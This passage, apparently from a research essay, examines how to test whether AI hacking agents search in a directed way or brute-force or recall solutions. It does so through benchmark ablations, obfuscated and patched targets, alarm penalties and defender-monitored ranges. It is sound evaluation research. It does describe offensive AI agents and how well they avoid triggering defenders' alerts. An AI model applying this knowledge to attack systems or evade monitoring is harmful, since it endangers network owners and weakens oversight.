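A cap on the number of actions would make the difference much clearer. With a limit of 20 actions, a blind search with 2 options per step always finishes, because it never needs more than 12. With 20 options per step, it finishes in about one of every 1,650 runs.

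Steps and options are hard to count outside a puzzle. If an analyst divides the same attack into 3 larger steps, the agent takes 3 actions per step and its factor rises from 2 to 5. Guessing a password could count as one option or as millions. An agent can also write a script that tries a thousand passwords, which looks like a single action unless the analyst counts each try.

The number of steps in the chain matters even in NetSecGame, where the researchers know every possible action. The language model's quickest win took 8 actions. If the chain has 8 steps, an average of 27.8 actions gives an effective branching factor of about 6, which is below the assumed range of 10 to 100 valid actions. If 5 lucky actions could have been enough, the factor is about 10, at the bottom of that range. Both figures make the agent look somewhat better than it was because they leave out the games it lost.

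### A formal measure of the search space

In October 2025, Song proposed a more general measure of the space that a language-model agent searches. Each state of the work is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the agent might move from the first to the second. The shortest distance to a goal is the fewest arrows needed to reach it.

The measure then counts every route to the goal, giving longer routes less weight. If N_n is the number of routes with n moves and x is a number between 0 and 1, the weighted count is

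P(x) = Σ N_n x^n.

The critical parameter is the smallest x at which P(x) reaches 1, and the coverage index is 1 minus that value. A higher index means the goal is easier to reach. With 64 routes of 6 moves each, P(x) is 64x^6, which reaches 1 when x is 1/2, so the index is 0.5. If the 64 routes had only 3 moves each, the critical parameter would be 1/4 and the index 0.75.

This index describes how reachable a goal is, but it can't separate brute force from direction because it counts only routes to the goal and ignores dead ends. An agent that might try anything has more arrows than one that makes only good moves, so its index is at least as high. The index also fails when only one route works. A single route gives x^n, which reaches 1 only when x is 1, so the index is zero however short the route is, the same score as for an unreachable goal. A hacking exercise with a single intended solution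 would come close to this case.

Song's test on fitting equations suggests a simpler measure, which is how often an agent goes in circles. Across 34,651 recorded moves from one equation to the next, the agent seldom did. After Song removed the rarer moves, only about 2% of the equations lay on a loop. Nobody appears to have applied this measure to hacking, but researchers could look for loops in hacking logs too. An orderly blind search would also avoid loops, so the measure would be more reliable for identifying bad searches than blind ones.

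### Withholding or delaying feedback

An agent learns from the results of its individual actions and from the final success check, so a good test would remove each separately. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) removed the first by preventing its system, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, from running anything.

| Tasks | Success with execution | Success without execution |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture-the-flag) | 59.1% | 17.5% |
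| BountyBench (exploiting flaws) | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| BountyBench (finding flaws) | 12.5% | 0% |
| CyberGym (reproducing flaws) | 31.5% | 14.3% |

No other part of the system mattered as much. However, both explanations predict a large drop here, because an agent that can't run anything loses the ability to act as well as the feedback. The same model with no tools solved 13.6% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench exploit tasks, so many of the remaining successes may have needed little search.

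Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, removed a stage after the search in which a model reviewed the agent's findings before they went into the report. Over 20 runs, with the analysis fixed in advance, removing this check lowered the median share of reported findings that were real from 47.1% to 35.3%. The share of known flaws that the agent found didn't change significantly, though 20 runs could easily miss a moderate change. The check clearly improved the reports, but there is no good evidence that it improved the search.

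Delaying feedback should separate the explanations better than removing it. Suppose the agent sees its results only after every fifth try. An orderly blind search of 20 options then needs 12.5 tries on average instead of 10.5, because it would have made most of those tries anyway. A searcher that learns from each answer is slowed more. For example, it can find a number between 1 and 20 by asking whether the number is greater than some other number. This takes at most 5 questions if each answer comes immediately, but up to 10 if the answers come in batches of five.

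If delaying feedback hardly affects how well an agent does, the agent either wasn't using its results to choose the next try or already knew what to do. Three models from 2025 did about as well without immediate feedback as with it on Yin and colleagues' hidden-rule puzzles. No published study appears to have run the same comparison on hacking tasks.

### Altered and patched copies

An agent that relies on remembering a particular target should do worse when researchers change the target's appearance but not its flaw. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) took 16 hacking challenges written in Python and generated 23 altered versions of each, all open to the same attack. They ran 13 configurations of models from 2025 five times on every version.

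| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Names in the code changed | 97.3% |
| Useless loops, conditions, functions and comments added | 64.0% |
| Both of these changes | 55.7% |
| Code disguised with an obfuscation tool | 28.4% |

Changing the names made almost no difference, so the agents weren't relying on recognizable names. The other drops may not be evidence of recall, since 97.9% of all failures happened because the agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens. Agents made almost twice as many tool calls when the code contained all four kinds of useless material, so the task had probably become longer as well as less familiar. Repeating the test with a larger budget would show how much of the drop came from the extra work.

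Each run allowed three flag submissions, and only 1.1% of failures came from using up all three. The agents evidently weren't guessing flags, though they could try as many commands as their tokens allowed. The challenges were easy, since Honarvar and colleagues had picked ones that models could already solve, and some required little more than running a program. Benkraouda and colleagues saw larger drops after renaming on harder challenges.

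NetSecGame gives an example of memorization. One attacker, trained by trial and error, won every game on five practice networks but lost every game on a sixth that differed only in its addresses. The language model's 95.1% win rate came from that sixth network, which it had never practised on.

Researchers can test an agent on a patched copy of the target, with the flaw fixed and everything else unchanged. An agent that understands the target should discover that the route is closed and look elsewhere, while a blind searcher would use up its whole budget as before. Fort's test with the corrected FreeBSD function applied this idea to finding flaws, and several models reported the same flaw in both versions. An equivalent test for a complete attack would close one route and open another, but nobody appears to have published one.

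### Flaws of an unknown kind

Altered copies still contain a familiar kind of flaw, so the model could be recalling the method. To rule that out as well, researchers would need to test the model on a kind of flaw that nobody had described before its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

So far, researchers have mostly tested agents on new examples of known kinds of problems. *MazeRunner* (2026) reports that earlier agents did much worse on Hack The Box machines released in 2026 than on older targets. Those agents gained command-line access only twice, while the researchers' own system gained it four times. Because some of the earlier agents had been finding published solutions through web searches, the researchers told them not to consult any and checked that they hadn't. The new machines were also more complex than the older targets, so unfamiliarity may explain only part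 of the drop.

*Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested the related task of separating real flaws from a scanner's false alarms. An agent scored 95.5% on F1 for flaws from 10 to 12 months after its model's training cutoff. F1 falls if the agent dismisses real flaws or accepts false ones. The agent's judgement evidently didn't depend on having seen those flaws in training. But the scanner had already done the searching, and the flaws were new examples of known kinds.

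New kinds of flaw are rare, and published descriptions of them can soon end up in training data. Researchers could instead make a model forget a kind of flaw it already knows. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) does this outside hacking, by removing a model's knowledge of famous algorithms and asking it to invent them again. Without hints, a small model recovered half of the 20 algorithms. Feedback from a stronger model raised its average success rate from 20.5% to 36.6%, but did not increase the number of algorithms it recovered.

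In a similar experiment, researchers could remove everything a model has learned about, for example, numbers that wrap around, and then give it the OpenBSD code. If the model still found the flaw in far fewer tries than a blind baseline, recall of similar bugs would be a poor explanation. The main difficulty would be confirming that the knowledge was gone, since related knowledge might survive in other forms. No one appears to have tried this with hacking.

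### Penalties and caps

In most tests, a wrong move only uses up tokens. Researchers could run the same attack several times, increasing the penalty for each wrong move or alarm from nothing to the loss of all access. A directed agent should respond by making fewer and better moves. A blind search can't do that, because it has no basis for choosing which attempts to drop.

In the six-step illustration, suppose each wrong try has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack. Blind search with 20 options per step then succeeds about 7% of the time, compared with about 86% for the agent that searches as if there were only 2.

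NetSecGame subtracts one point for each action but awards 100 points for success, so the language model still averaged 72 points in the games it won. Ondřej and colleagues didn't vary the penalty, so we can't tell from their results whether a larger one would have made the model more careful.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with and without AI agents defending the network. On simulated networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag without defenders and none against the most effective defence. On a simulated company network, it compromised 45% fewer machines and advanced at a third of the speed when defenders were present. But the defenders also repaired weaknesses, so the attacker may have failed because there was little left to exploit. A test of how well an attacker chooses its moves should use defenders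 that only watch for attacks and block them.

*ZERO-APT* (2026) has a more suitable design, in which a defender of one of three strengths reads the activity logs. The weakest defender has noisy logs and no detection rules, the next has clean logs and four rules, and the strongest also knows the attacker's usual methods. If an agent's success rate barely changed between levels, the agent was probably making few suspicious moves. Mamun and colleagues leave to future work the question of how easily defenders could detect their agents, and AISI's ranges don't penalize agents for triggering alerts.

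He et al. capped their system at between 1 and 20 rounds on Cybench. Gemini 3 Pro reached its best result at about 13 rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro needed about 17 and finished lower. If directed search explains the agents' success, a better model should need fewer rounds, but the cap also limited how much thinking and preparation the system could do. A cleaner test would limit only failed actions against the live target and leave reasoning and offline practice unlimited. No one appears to have run that test either.

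### Combining the tests

These tests would be more informative if researchers combined them, giving an agent familiar and unfamiliar targets of equal difficulty, each with a loose and a tight cap on failed actions. An agent that relied on recall would succeed on familiar targets and fail on unfamiliar ones under either cap. An agent that relied on brute force would succeed under the loose cap and fail under the tight one, whether or not the target was familiar. A directed agent should succeed in all four conditions, though somewhat less often on unfamiliar targets under the tight cap.

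Moutesidis used a similar four-way design, with 40 runs, to test which part of the checking stage mattered. The model reviewer removed false findings, while fixed acceptance rules alone removed none.

A test of how agents search would need more runs than that. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 40% takes about 95 runs in each of the four conditions, or 380 in total. They would cost about $32,000 at $85 per run, the cost of AISI's longest runs with Opus 4.5. None of the studies described here combines these conditions, and the models in their published results, such as gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind the current ones.
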